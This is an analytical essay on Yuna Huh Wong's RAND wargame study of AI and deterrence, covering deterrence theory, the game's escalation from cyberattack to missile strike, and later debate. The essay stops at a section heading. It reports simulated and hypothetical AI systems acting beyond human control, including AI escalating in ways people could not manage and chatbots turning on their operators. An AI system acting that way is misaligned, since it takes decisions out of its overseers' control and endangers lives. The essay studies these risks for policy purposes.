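# Yuna Huh Wong's Wargaming of AI and Deterrence

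## Who is Yuna Huh Wong, and what did her RAND study ask?

Yuna Huh Wong is an American defence analyst who designs wargames, simulated conflicts in which the players' decisions shape events. She is the lead author of *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit policy research institution. Deterrence means convincing an opponent not to act because the losses or risks will outweigh the gain. Until now, it has involved people deterring other people. Wong and eight colleagues asked what changes when machines make some of the decisions at "machine speed", too fast for a person to review each step.

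In its summary of the study, RAND also raises the question of signalling, the actions and words countries use to show resolve or restraint, and asks where miscalculation might lead to fighting that neither side wanted. Wong put it more briefly in a 2020 RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming*: "If you make decisions at machine speeds, can things escalate at machine speeds?" Junichi Fukuda, who discussed the study for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation in December 2020, said that besides humans deterring each other, humans will have to deter machines, machines will deter humans, and machines will deter other machines.

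### Deterrence and its conditions

The usual definition of deterrence comes from the political scientists Alexander George and Richard Smoke. McCallion (2025) explains in *Grand Strategy* that a state can deter an adversary in two ways. It can convince the adversary that an attack would fail, which strategists call denial, or it can threaten a punishment so heavy that even a successful attack would not be worth it. A country that mines its beaches is using denial, while a country that promises to bomb the invader's ports is threatening punishment.

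Fukuda lists three conditions for deterrence to work. The opponent must be rational, since no threat will stop a commander who would attack whatever the consequences. The defender must be able to carry out the threat, because a promise to sink an invasion fleet is empty if the defender's missiles cannot reach the ships. The defender must also signal its intentions credibly, since a weapon the opponent has never heard of cannot deter them.

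These conditions often fail even among humans. Fukuda points out that an opponent may be rational in ways the other side does not recognise, and that the force needed to impress one government may not impress another. Since 2006, US strategy documents have therefore referred to "tailored" deterrence, fitted to a particular adversary and situation. Tailoring takes years of learning what the other side values and fears. Wong's question matters here because a machine that takes over part of the decision may have none of that understanding, and the people facing it may not understand the machine.

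The United States and China, the two countries at the centre of Wong's wargame, think about deterrence somewhat differently. According to Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, American military leaders distinguish deterrence from compellence, which means forcing an opponent to do something. Chinese scholars tend to blend the two, and some Chinese military writers treat a limited use of force as a way to deter. A warning shot from one side could look to the other like the start of a war.

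Extended deterrence means deterring an attack on an ally, as the United States does for Japan and South Korea. It is harder to make believable than deterring an attack on oneself, because the defender is promising to fight for someone else's territory. Sacks gives the example of West Berlin, where the United States sent an Army brigade in 1961 to discourage a Soviet invasion. The strategist Glenn Snyder compared such troops to a plate-glass window that an attacker has to smash, after which everyone expects the defender's main forces to respond. Deploying them also takes money and effort in advance, which signals resolve. Much of this logic depends on the presence of people, so Wong's team had reason to ask whether unmanned ships and aircraft would reassure an ally as well as soldiers do.

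### How a crisis gets out of hand

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side considers significant. Governments sometimes escalate on purpose, but Sacks also distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation. Accidental escalation results from an event that nobody intended, such as an air-defence system shooting down an airliner misidentified as a bomber. Inadvertent escalation results from a deliberate act that one side did not expect the other to see as escalatory.

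Burgess Laird, one of Wong's co-authors, gives a good example of inadvertent escalation in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). He imagines a war in the Baltics around 2030 in which NATO sends swarms of autonomous weapons against Russian air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO sees this as an ordinary step in driving out an invasion. But Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same networks, so Moscow could take the attack as the start of a campaign to disarm it. Better engineering reduces accidents, but it wouldn't prevent this misunderstanding, because the weapons all work as intended.

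Crisis stability is the degree to which rivals in a crisis can avoid war because neither feels pressed to strike first. If two air forces park their planes on open runways, either could destroy the other in a morning. Whoever waits may lose everything, so both have a reason to attack early. Strong shelters for the planes would ease that pressure. Laird worries that weapons acting at machine speed could bring it back, since a government that fears a sudden, decisive attack has less time to think and more reason to strike first.

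### Thinking machines and the human loop

A "thinking machine", as Fukuda explains the phrase, is an autonomous system equipped with artificial intelligence. Autonomous here means that the machine or program, once activated, chooses and carries out actions without further human instruction. Not all such systems are robots. Some are "autonomous at rest", which is to say software with no body of its own, and others are "autonomous in motion", such as drones. Fukuda takes from Wong's report a grid that combines this difference with the speed of decision:

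| | Decides at machine speed | Slow enough for people to take part |
|---|---|---|
| **At rest** | Programs that counter cyber or electronic attack | Command software that combines sensor data and advises a commander |
| **In motion** | Missile defences on warships; systems that intercept rockets fired at a vehicle | Loitering weapons that search for a target; smart decoys; supply vehicles |

Military writers describe the human role in these systems as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, as when an officer decides whether to fire on a target that the command software has picked out. A human on the loop supervises and can interrupt, as when a ship's missile defence fires by itself while a crew member watches, ready to stop it. With a human out of the loop, the person has no part in the decision. Fukuda regards this as unavoidable in cyber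 defence, where waiting for approval would cause critical delays. Even when approval is required, a person who cannot see why the software recommends a strike may do little more than follow the recommendation.

### Why analysts play wargames

In a wargame, players make decisions in a fictional conflict and then deal with the consequences. GAO, the US government's audit office, distinguishes wargames from military exercises, which move real forces and equipment, and from modelling and simulation, which analysts generally use to produce numbers. Wargaming centres on human decision-making. In a profile by Snyder and Callahan (2022), in *Insights on Women Wargamers, Researchers and Leaders*, Wong describes it as "a way to model warfighting without the weapons". The modern form dates from the early nineteenth century, when a Prussian artillery officer invented Kriegsspiel, German for "wargame".

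Wong defines "wargame" more narrowly than the Pentagon does. In *Is the Department of Defense Making Enough Progress in Wargaming?*, Wong and Heath (2021) argued that participants who receive a fixed scenario and present their plan for it are only planning. In their view, a proper wargame has a thinking adversary and adjudication, meaning that someone decides the result of each move. They also preferred a series of games to a single event.

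Thomas Schelling, an economist and later Nobel laureate who worked on wargames at RAND, gave the best-known argument for wargaming in a 1987 essay, the main passages of which the blog Conversable Economist reprinted in 2020. Schelling granted that games motivate people and let them try out policies they would not yet want to propose seriously, but these advantages did not show that a game could find anything ordinary analysis would miss. His argument that it could rested on what he called an impossibility theorem, that no person, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". An opponent in a game can think of some of those things. In the 2020 interview, Wong cited Schelling's remark to explain what games are good for.

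Schelling's experience supports this. In an interview with the broadcaster WGBH, he recalled crisis games from the early 1960s in which officials from the United States, and sometimes from other NATO governments, played as a red team and a blue team supervised by a control team. Schelling had expected it to be easy to push the players to the brink of nuclear war. The control team fed them false information about each other to make them more aggressive, but it rarely worked. Schelling explained that senior officials were cautious people who could not bring themselves to be reckless even in a game, and who assumed that the Soviets were much the same. One multinational game tested a plan that set out in advance what the allies would do at each stage of a crisis, but the players then argued about which stage they were in instead of what to do next.

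The theorem explains why a game can produce something new, but it doesn't show that the outcome is likely to happen or that the players will draw the right lesson from it. Wong and Heath acknowledged that little or no empirical research showed that wargaming promotes learning or creative thinking. They also warned of "negative learning", in which a game strengthens a mistaken belief the players already held.

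### Wong's career

Wong trained in political science and quantitative analysis before she turned to wargames. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, where she now works, she has a bachelor's degree in political science and economics from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a master's in political science from Columbia and a doctorate in policy analysis from the Pardee RAND Graduate School. Her dissertation was about noncombatants in urban operations by the American military. Military simulations of city fighting need to account for what residents do, and Wong worked on this with agent-based modelling, which gives each simulated person rules of behaviour and lets them interact.

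She also worked for the Marine Corps as an operations research analyst, applying mathematical and statistical methods to military decisions. Later, at a conference that Snyder and Callahan date to 2011, Wong happened to see people playing what wargamers call a BOGGSAT, a "Bunch of Guys and Gals Sitting Around Tables", and took up gaming as a hobby. The hobby became useful in 2015, when Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, and General Paul Selva, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pressed the Pentagon to revive wargaming but there were too few experienced people to teach it. Over the following years, Wong and others organised conferences to give newly assigned officers some practice.

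At RAND, Wong worked on *Next-Generation Wargaming for the U.S. Marine Corps*, a 2019 report that compared wargaming tools and set out options for the Marines at low, medium and high levels of resources. She also co-led Hedgemony, a strategy game that RAND developed for the Pentagon to support the 2018 National Defense Strategy. One side plays the Defense Department and divides limited resources between modernising its forces, changing their size and make-up, and stationing them around the world. Other players can play China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. RAND later prepared a boxed edition for students and officers. By May 2020, Wong was codirector of RAND's Center for Gaming.

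Wong left RAND soon afterwards. By February 2021, when the article with Heath appeared, she was a research analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres. She had also founded the Women's Wargaming Network, which began at a wargaming conference in 2020. In a release the institute published after the network's first in-person event, Wong said that women in the field too often end up taking notes while men design and adjudicate the games (IDA 2021). Sometime after March 2022 she moved to the Johns Hopkins laboratory, where she leads a team that works on subjects ranging from nuclear deterrence among several powers to digital wargaming. She also teaches a course on artificial intelligence and national security at Georgetown University.

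### The study as a document

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* came out at the end of February 2020 and is 122 pages long. Wong's eight co-authors were Sebastian Joon Bae, Robert Button, Aaron Frank, Benjamin Harris, Burgess Laird, Osonde Osoba, Randall Steeb and John Yurchak. RAND peer-reviews all its research reports. It lists no sponsor on its page for the study.

RAND calls the report "exploratory" and an initial examination, and it covers only conventional (non-nuclear) crises and conflicts. This limit matters because the study of deterrence developed around nuclear weapons. Laird extended the argument to nuclear weapons a few months later in the commentary on Russia, which was separate work.

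Wong's team had little direct evidence. Fukuda noted at the end of 2020 that neither the United States nor China had yet deployed thinking machines to the front on a large scale, so there was no war or crisis between such forces to study. The team could learn something about technical failure from past incidents in which automated weapons had struck friendly or civilian targets, but not how two governments would interpret each other's machines. To study that, they built a wargame set in a future East Asia where China is the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance against it, and all of them have autonomous systems.

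## What happened in the wargame, and how much can one game show?

Fukuda, writing for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, gives the fullest account of how Wong's game unfolded, based on a chapter of about twenty pages in the RAND report.

Neither Wong nor Fukuda says how many people played, whether they were officers, diplomats or analysts, or whether anyone from Japan played the Japanese side. They also leave out the number of turns, how much time each turn represented and how the team decided whether an attack had succeeded. South Korea is part of the scenario, but Fukuda reports no South Korean moves.

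### From a cyberattack to a missile strike

The game began with China declaring that it would impose its will on the region. The United States answered with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, a centralised AI system that helped Chinese commanders make decisions. The attack achieved little because China had not modernised its carriers enough for the loss to matter much.

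Japan and the United States then held a large joint exercise around the Senkaku Islands, an uninhabited group that Japan controls and China claims, to show that they could defend the area. They set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy, so the ships could shoot down incoming missiles without anyone's approval. China watched the exercise but took no action.

On instructions from its AI, China then sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. A blockade normally aims to cut off a country's trade, and Japan has many other ports. The American side was bewildered and saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.

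China then escalated. It began unrestricted submarine operations, which means attacking civilian ships as well as warships, and it used AI and drones launched from ships to keep Japanese civilian vessels in port. During this campaign, China sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent forces, including unmanned autonomous aircraft, to hunt the submarines, and China shot the aircraft down. Although nobody had died so far, Japan and the United States decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable and sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard.

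China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on the Japanese and American fleets around the Senkakus. The fleets' missile defences responded, but the ships suffered some damage and casualties. The allies withdrew beyond the range of China's missiles, and China declared victory. Play stopped there, although the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had gone on.

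Before the game, Wong's team had speculated about a war in which "only robots destroy each other and nobody even cares or notices". When the RAND interviewer asked Wong which moments stood out, she chose the first human deaths, which "really raised the temperature" and made it a different game. In Fukuda's sequence, the dead were the submarine's crew. Japan and the United States had lost only machines when they chose to kill people. The threat to Japan's shipping may have mattered as much to that choice as the lost ship and aircraft, but the fighting did not stay limited to machines.

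### What RAND took from the game

The first of RAND's four insights from the game is that manned systems may be better for deterrence than unmanned ones. Fukuda thinks China may have seen the unmanned cargo ship and anti-submarine aircraft as low-risk targets because attacking them killed nobody, and he counts this low psychological threshold among the causes of the escalation. Sacks says unmanned forces may also make it politically easier for a government to launch an operation, because it puts fewer of its own people in danger.

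The end of the game fits less well with the idea that having crews aboard deters attacks. The fleets around the Senkakus had people aboard, but China attacked them after it lost a submarine crew. Crews may make an opponent hesitate to attack first, but their deaths also give their own government a reason to retaliate.

RAND's second insight is that replacing manned systems with unmanned ones may not look like a reduced security commitment. For example, Washington might replace a crewed destroyer in Japan with several unmanned vessels without Tokyo concluding that the United States had lost interest. Fukuda's account describes no move of this kind, so the finding may have come from the players' discussions. Who played Japan also matters a good deal, since an American analyst might be easier to reassure than a Japanese cabinet. RAND is more cautious about the implications, saying that autonomous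 and unmanned systems could affect extended deterrence and America's ability to assure its allies.

If both insights are right, an unmanned force could reassure the ally it protects but deter the opponent less than a manned one would. For example, Japan could feel as safe as before even though China had become more willing to shoot.

Players also put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve and commitment, as in the exercise near the Senkakus. Sacks, who cites the game chapter on this point, explains that openly switching a weapon to autonomous operation means humans no longer decide whether to fire, so an attacker can't hope that a nervous captain will hold back.

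This works only if the opponent knows about the switch. A warship looks much the same from a distance whichever setting its missile defences are on, so its owner has to announce or demonstrate the change, and the opponent has to believe it. Sacks adds that the weapon must also behave predictably, or the threat is a bluff. China did hold back during the exercise, but Fukuda doesn't say whether the Chinese players knew about the setting or had planned to attack. Missile defences are also a mild case, since they fire at incoming weapons. The same switch on a weapon that searches for targets would be far more alarming, and an opponent might respond by attacking sooner.

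### Did speed cause the escalation?

The last of the four insights answers Wong's original question. RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame". But RAND's summary, Wong's interview and Fukuda's account don't identify the episode behind this claim.

The game clearly included inadvertent escalation. China deliberately attacked unmanned ships and aircraft, apparently without expecting Japan and the United States to respond by sinking a submarine and killing its crew.

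Evidence of escalation at machine speed is harder to find in the game. In his RAND commentary on Russia, Laird wrote that in such escalation military action would move faster than political decisions, and leaders would lose the time they need to exchange signals and look for a diplomatic way out. In Fukuda's account, the players mostly seem to have had time. The American side had time to puzzle over the one-ship blockade, which lasted long enough to fail. Japan and the United States tolerated the loss of a cargo ship, and then of several aircraft, before they decided to sink a submarine. Fukuda blames the two sides' different views of China's actions, the obscurity of the machines' behaviour and the low threshold for attacking unmanned targets, all of which could also cause trouble in a slow crisis.

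The loss of the anti-submarine aircraft is the best candidate for escalation caused by speed. An air-defence system on an automatic setting could have shot them down before any Chinese officer had considered how Japan and the United States would react. The cargo ship might have been sunk in a similar way, since China was using AI against Japanese shipping at the time. But Fukuda doesn't say whether a person or a machine made either decision. The missile attack on the fleets would have been very fast for the people aboard, but he describes it as retaliation, which suggests that China had chosen to escalate before the attack began.

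Machine speed is also hard to represent in a game that people play. A team may need twenty minutes to discuss a decision that software would make in a fraction of a second. Designers can handle this with a rule, such as letting any system set to full autonomy return fire before its owner's next turn. If Wong's team used a rule like that, the rule would have caused some of the escalation at machine speed, and it would be important to know how they chose it.

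Wong's own description is broader than RAND's. In the RAND interview, she said that the machines "escalated in ways that humans didn't expect and couldn't manage". People may be unable to manage a machine because it acts too quickly or because they don't understand what it is doing. The one-ship blockade confused the American players even though it wasn't fast. It was also one of the mildest moves in the game, though it is the one Fukuda most clearly attributes to an AI. The serious trouble started after the blockade failed and China looked for something stronger. It isn't clear whether the AI or the Chinese players chose the submarine campaign.

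On these accounts, the game is a fairly good illustration of inadvertent escalation between forces that use autonomous systems, but a much weaker one of escalation caused by speed. A pause for human approval should help prevent escalation if speed is the problem, but it may do little if each side misreads the other, because the American players misread the blockade even though they had plenty of time to think.

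### What a single game can support

Fukuda warns that a wargame's outcome depends on its participants, so a real crisis might go differently. A different Chinese team might have ignored the AI's advice or given up after the blockade failed.

League and Dawson, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, explain why the effects of players are so hard to remove. People's backgrounds bias their decisions in ways that are difficult to measure, and their physical and mental state changes from day to day. Games also give players a strong bias towards action that real life does not, probably because people who have set aside a day to play a war don't want to spend it waiting for diplomacy. The officials in Schelling's games of the early 1960s were cautious instead, so the bias presumably depends on who is playing. Without knowing who Wong's players were, it is hard to say whether they were more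 or less aggressive than real governments would be.

League and Dawson also note that wargamers normally run only a few games, with uncontrolled variables, because resources are limited, although researchers in other sciences would not accept this. The accounts of Wong's study by RAND, Wong and Fukuda all describe one game, and none mentions a comparison game without AI.

The most serious limit for Wong's question is probably the lack of a comparison. Blockades, attacks on merchant ships and revenge for a lost crew can all happen in a war where people make all the decisions. Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign, for example, helped bring the United States into the First World War in 1917. In the game, China also left more of its decisions to machines than the other side did, exposed more of its people to attack, and had different aims and players. Any of these differences could help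 explain why China set the pace of the escalation.

Playing again without the AI would not have solved this. In a series of posts in 2020, Wong warned that people can credit a new weapon with results that came from what the players learned by replaying the game. Suppose a team defends an island with its existing forces and loses, then plays again with a new drone and wins. The drone may have made the difference, but by the second game the team also knew where the enemy would land. If Wong's players had repeated their crisis without AI, they would already have seen a dispute over shipping end in a missile attack. They might well have been more careful the second time, and the researchers could have mistaken the effect of that experience for the effect of removing the AI.

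A better comparison randomly assigns different players to each version of the game, which takes many more people. The 2023 crisis games in *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, used a randomised design. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of vehicle in ground combat.

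The game is also limited because people played the machines' part. The American players' confusion over the blockade is evidence of how people respond when a machine does something odd, but the blockade itself is only evidence of what somebody thought an AI might recommend. Likewise, when Wong says that "the machines escalated", she is describing how people thought machines might behave. A real system might behave more conventionally, or do something nobody at the table would have imagined. A separate article in War on the Rocks makes the general point that wargame data is fundamentally human data.

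The same article argues that a game played only once or twice is still valuable, because analysts can study how the players reached their decisions as well as what they decided. Players in this game mistakenly thought that unmanned ships and aircraft were fairly safe to attack. Real officers could make the same mistake, and planners can look for it in their own war plans. Anyone who believes that a fight between unmanned forces will naturally stay limited also has to explain why this one didn't. Nobody can estimate from one game, however, how often a real fight would spread.

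What players learn is harder to control. Wong's 2020 posts also warned that wargames can teach false lessons, a problem she and Heath later discussed as negative learning. An American officer might conclude from one invented example in this game that Chinese AI will order pointless blockades. A Chinese planner who read about the game might infer that a large missile attack makes the United States back down. But China's victory depended on when play stopped, and with another turn the American side might have gone after the carriers.

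Later writers can also make a game sound more conclusive than it was. Sacks wrote in 2023 that "recent wargames have demonstrated" that autonomous systems understand signals less well than humans do. He cites a page of Wong's report outside the chapter on the game. RAND lists the point under the study's implications for deterrence, separately from the game's insights, and says only that machines will "likely" be worse at understanding human signals.

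## Why would machine decisions make deterrence harder?

Wong's team explained the game's escalation by looking at whether people or machines made most of each side's decisions, and whether the forces each side could lose were mostly manned or unmanned. Fukuda's article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives RAND's assessment of the safest and the most dangerous combinations. The "in between" entries in this table are an inference from the same reasoning.

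| | Forces at risk mainly unmanned | Forces at risk mainly manned |
|---|---|---|
| **People make most decisions** | Lowest risk of escalation, cheapest mistakes (Japan and the United States in the game) | In between |
| **Machines make most decisions** | In between | Highest risk of escalation, costliest mistakes (China in the game) |

Suppose a missile sinks an unmanned American patrol boat. No sailors have died, and if people are in charge, an admiral can ask whether the attack was a mistake before responding. Now suppose a machine fires at an ambiguous radar track before any officer has looked at it, and the enemy's reply hits a ship with two hundred people aboard. An error is more likely in the second case, and the government that lost sailors has a much stronger reason to retaliate.

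In the game, China left many decisions to AI but still had crews on much of its equipment because it had modernised slowly. Japan and the United States had the lower-risk arrangement, with more decisions left to people and fewer crews on their equipment. Fukuda attributes the escalation to this difference, because China's AI confused the Americans, and people on the allied side then decided to sink a Chinese submarine, killing its crew. RAND also concludes that different mixes of humans and machines could change how two sides escalate. To judge its safety, a country therefore has to consider the other side's forces as well as its own.

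That arrangement also put the allies at a disadvantage, because China largely decided when to escalate and they reacted. Fukuda expects the side that observes, decides and acts faster to have an overwhelming advantage in future wars, so he doubts that anyone can stop countries from adopting these systems. A navy might accept the danger of machine decisions because it thinks waiting for its officers would lose the battle. The game only partly supports Fukuda's view, since the United States made the opening cyberattack and the blockade that China's AI ordered achieved nothing.

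### Which systems are most dangerous?

RAND's other framework, the grid in Figure 8.2 of the report, sorts individual systems by physical form and decision speed. Fukuda uses it to compare the systems' risks.

Fukuda warns that an automatic cyber counterattack could cause serious escalation even though nothing physical has moved. The software for an F-35 fighter's helmet display is slower and carries less risk. It combines sensor information on the pilot's visor, but the pilot still decides what to do.

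Faster systems are generally riskier, but Fukuda allows for exceptions. A loitering weapon can leave time for a person to approve the attack. A tank's anti-rocket system is much faster, but it only responds to something already flying at the tank. What a system can attack may matter as much as how quickly it decides. Fukuda thinks slower physical systems, such as loitering weapons, will become the most common kind.

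### Can autonomy take time away, or buy it?

In his own 2020 essay on Russia, Laird worries that once fighting has begun, a government that fears losing at machine speed might escalate while it still can, possibly to nuclear weapons. American planners want to act faster than an opponent can respond, which may work well against a country like Iraq or Serbia. Laird argues that against a nuclear power, the same speed could leave political leaders unable to control the war.

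Governments might also take dangerous precautions in peacetime. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, suggest that a state afraid of a sudden disarming attack could automate more of its nuclear launch process, put its weapons on higher alert or let field commanders decide when to fire. Each step would save time but remove a chance to stop a mistake.

The same authors argue that autonomy might instead give leaders more time. Modern sensors produce more data than human analysts can handle. If software sorted through it quickly, leaders might learn that an opponent's forces were still in their bases and not have to assume the worst. An opponent who knew its preparations would be visible would also have less reason to try a surprise attack.

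Horowitz and colleagues also describe Perimeter, a Soviet system reportedly designed to guarantee nuclear retaliation. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it could not reach the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to duty officers in a bunker. Former Soviet officers said it was meant to calm their own leaders, who would not need to launch on an uncertain warning if retaliation was assured. Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was and whether the Soviet Union ever put it into service.

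Laird worries mostly about automated weapons, while the hopeful argument depends mainly on automated information and communications, so both could be right. But a government that learns of an attack ten minutes earlier gains little if the attack also arrives ten minutes sooner. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that reacting at machine speed might help if only one side does it but cause harm if both do.

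### Machines may miss an offer to stop

Even if a war moved slowly enough for diplomacy, machines might misread the other side's signals. Laird gives the example of a country that reduces its attacks to show restraint or make room for negotiations. A human commander might recognise the signal, but an autonomous weapon instructed to exploit every tactical opportunity might attack harder, which would give the first country good reason not to try restraint again.

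Laird adds that a machine could mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack. RAND expects machines to have particular trouble with de-escalation. One likely reason is that a threat usually involves something sensors can detect, such as ships leaving port, while restraint often means that something hasn't happened. For example, a quiet radar could mean its crew wants a ceasefire, or that the radar has broken down.

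Laird's example assumes a weapon with a narrow goal. Its designers could add a rule to hold fire whenever the enemy does, but then an enemy could pause just long enough to reload. A more capable system might consider diplomatic messages, though it would still have to judge whether they were sincere. Laird acknowledges that people often misjudge this too. A safer arrangement would alert a person to the pause and give them the authority and time to stop the weapons.

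### People may not understand the machines

Fukuda points out that commanders may not understand how their own machines reach decisions, let alone the enemy's. This weakens deterrence because a threat such as "Cross this line and we will fire" persuades an opponent to stop only if stopping will keep them safe. A commander who can't predict a weapon's behaviour can't reliably promise that it will fire if the opponent crosses the line and hold fire otherwise. Sacks mentions chatbots that the Chinese Communist Party developed in 2017 to spread its messages but that ended up calling the party corrupt and incompetent.

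A machine can also mislead its owners by confirming what they already believe. During the Cold War, the KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN to compare American and Soviet strength and warn when the Soviet Union would need to strike first. Horowitz and colleagues explain that intelligence officers tended to supply information that matched their leaders' fears of an American attack. The program's assessments then reinforced those fears, which peaked during a NATO exercise in 1983. Because many Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, they may have found its numbers especially convincing.

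### Accidents with automated weapons

Two American accidents with highly automated weapons are examples of the kind of technical failure that RAND suggests learning from. In 1988, the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iran Air airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2017).

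Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how the Patriot system classified the Tornado as the kind of missile that attacks air-defence sites. The American crew followed the system's recommendation and shot the aircraft down in what they thought was self-defence, killing both people aboard.

In both Patriot accidents, people had the final decision. Horowitz and colleagues cite Army investigators who found that operators had a habit of "trusting the system without question". This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement despite evidence against it. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon and its contractors developed the software. It attributes the Patriot's malfunction to a disconnect between the contractors and the soldiers who would use the system, and argues that such development choices set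 users up to fail.

The accidents show a weakness in RAND's table. A Patriot battery nominally belonged in the row where people make the decisions, but its operators had largely left those decisions to the machine. A military that wants the safety of human decisions needs to give people enough time, information and training to disagree with the software.

It is less clear that such accidents start wars. Horowitz and colleagues note that accidents have often raised tensions between countries but have not led to escalation. The Patriots hit friendly aircraft, so nobody had a reason to retaliate. The danger would be greater if a similar mistake killed an opponent's crew during a crisis in which both sides already expected an attack.

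### Cheap targets and valuable crews

Real rules, as well as the game, give some support to the belief that attacking unmanned targets has few consequences. CNAS (2024) describes a Russian fighter that dumped fuel and flew in front of an American drone. If the drone had carried a crew, these actions would have violated a US-Russian agreement on incidents at sea.

Deterrence becomes harder when the two sides value a machine differently. An attacker may see a drone as a piece of equipment, while its owner sees it as a convoy's only protection. Still, unmanned forces can absorb an attack without much escalation. Experimental wargames described in War on the Rocks showed that players could respond more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a manned aircraft.

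The study's findings about crews are in tension, because the pressure to retaliate for their deaths also makes a commitment credible. Without that pressure, the American brigade in West Berlin would have been a much weaker deterrent.

Crews make a war less likely overall only if they prevent enough attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unmanned patrol has a 20 per cent chance of being attacked, and that one attack in ten leads to a wider war. The overall risk of a wider war is then 2 per cent. If a manned patrol had a 5 per cent chance of being attacked, but half of those attacks led to a wider war, the risk would be 2.5 per cent. If the crews reduced the chance of an attack to 2 per cent, the risk would be 1 per cent, lower than for the unmanned patrol.

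Putting a crew aboard a ship could deter attacks much less when machines decide whether to strike, even though the risk of escalation would remain. A human opponent may hesitate to kill two hundred sailors, but a weapon that doesn't take the crew into account will not. The sailors' government would still face the same pressure to retaliate after their deaths.

### Could AI tests deter a rival?

Wong has also argued, in posts from August 2020, that publicised AI tests might themselves strengthen deterrence because rivals overestimate American technology. That month, an algorithm from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a series of simulated dogfights for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency (Everstine, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*). The work has since moved to real aircraft, and *DARPA, U.S. Air Force Fly AI-Controlled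 F-16* (King, 2026) describes flights in which an AI agent controls a modified fighter.

Sacks similarly argues that revealing a new autonomous weapon in a large demonstration might deter China more than keeping it secret, because China would probably assume that the United States was hiding something better. This fits the point in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that a threat's effectiveness depends on how the adversary perceives it.

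But a rival who overestimates a weapon may also panic. Horowitz and colleagues warn that leaders who believe automation threatens their nuclear forces may raise alert levels or delegate launch authority, even if they are wrong. A rival might be less willing to start an air war after seeing a fighter that wins dogfights, but could decide to use its missiles early after seeing drones that find hidden launchers. Wong's suggestion therefore seems more convincing for weapons that would defeat an attack than for those that could disarm an opponent.

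### What RAND recommended

RAND recommended more work on deterrence theory and other frameworks that take AI and autonomous systems into account. Analysts disagree about how much of the existing theory will still apply. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* argues that it no longer does, whereas the Perry World House article starts from the established conditions for deterrence and examines how AI affects them. The second approach seems more useful for Wong's problem, since a missed signal or an unconvincing threat can already undermine deterrence between people.

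RAND also recommended evaluating the escalatory potential of new systems and, separately, of new operating concepts (how forces plan to use them). The same drone can be fairly harmless when it guards a harbour and very provocative when it follows a nuclear-armed submarine, a difference that a test of its accuracy would not reveal. In her RAND interview, Wong said that planners should ask before a crisis, while they can still change the designs, whether some systems are "inherently more escalatory".

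The remaining recommendation was to wargame more scenarios at the operational and strategic levels, which cover whole campaigns and national leaders' decisions. This would help show which parts of the escalation came from the particular scenario in Wong's game.

None of the four recommendations calls for banning autonomous weapons or requiring a person to approve every attack. Fukuda explains that arms control would be difficult because many of these systems use civilian technology or consist only of software, so inspectors could not count them as they count missiles. RAND's proposals are more modest and would be easier for one country to carry out alone, but they require a military to be willing to delay or change a useful weapon because of how an opponent might react.

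## How was the study received, and what have later wargames found?

Few writers have criticised Wong's study in print. Those who engage with it mostly borrow a point for an argument of their own.

Fukuda's article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation applied the study to Japan. China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030 and to largely complete its military modernisation by 2035, so a conflict with forces like those in the game was a real possibility. The result was uncomfortable for Japan because the allies had lost the initiative under the safer arrangement, in which humans made more of the decisions. Even so, Fukuda didn't conclude that Japan should let machines make more decisions.

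Sacks made the fullest use of the finding that players showed resolve through autonomous settings. He imagined a blockade by unmanned ships that fire on any foreign vessel within a set distance. If the ships work reliably and the approaching navy knows it, both sides know where the line is. Sacks considered this the most stable case. If the ships work but the navy doubts it, the navy may sail in. If they are unreliable but the navy believes in them, the bluff lasts until somebody finds out. If they are unreliable and the owner hasn't convinced anyone that they work, both sides are guessing. He therefore favoured testing such weapons openly, though he offered little evidence that opponents would take the signal as intended. He also cited Wong's report when he called for research on how mixtures of manned and unmanned forces affect escalation.

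The sharpest criticism is indirect. In 2024, CSIS complained that nobody had tested claims about AI and escalation, which rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and "illustrative wargames". Its examples included the claim that the speed of autonomous weapons could cause inadvertent escalation. CSIS didn't name Wong's game in this complaint, but the description fits it fairly well.

A second RAND team reached a related conclusion without running a wargame. In *Disrupting Deterrence* (2022), Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues examined eight emerging technologies for the US Air Force, using strategy documents, existing research and assessments of each technology. They concluded that a single technology rarely causes deterrence to fail. They worried more about several forms of automation interacting, which they thought could seriously weaken the stability of deterrence.

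### Does it matter what people know about a rival's AI?

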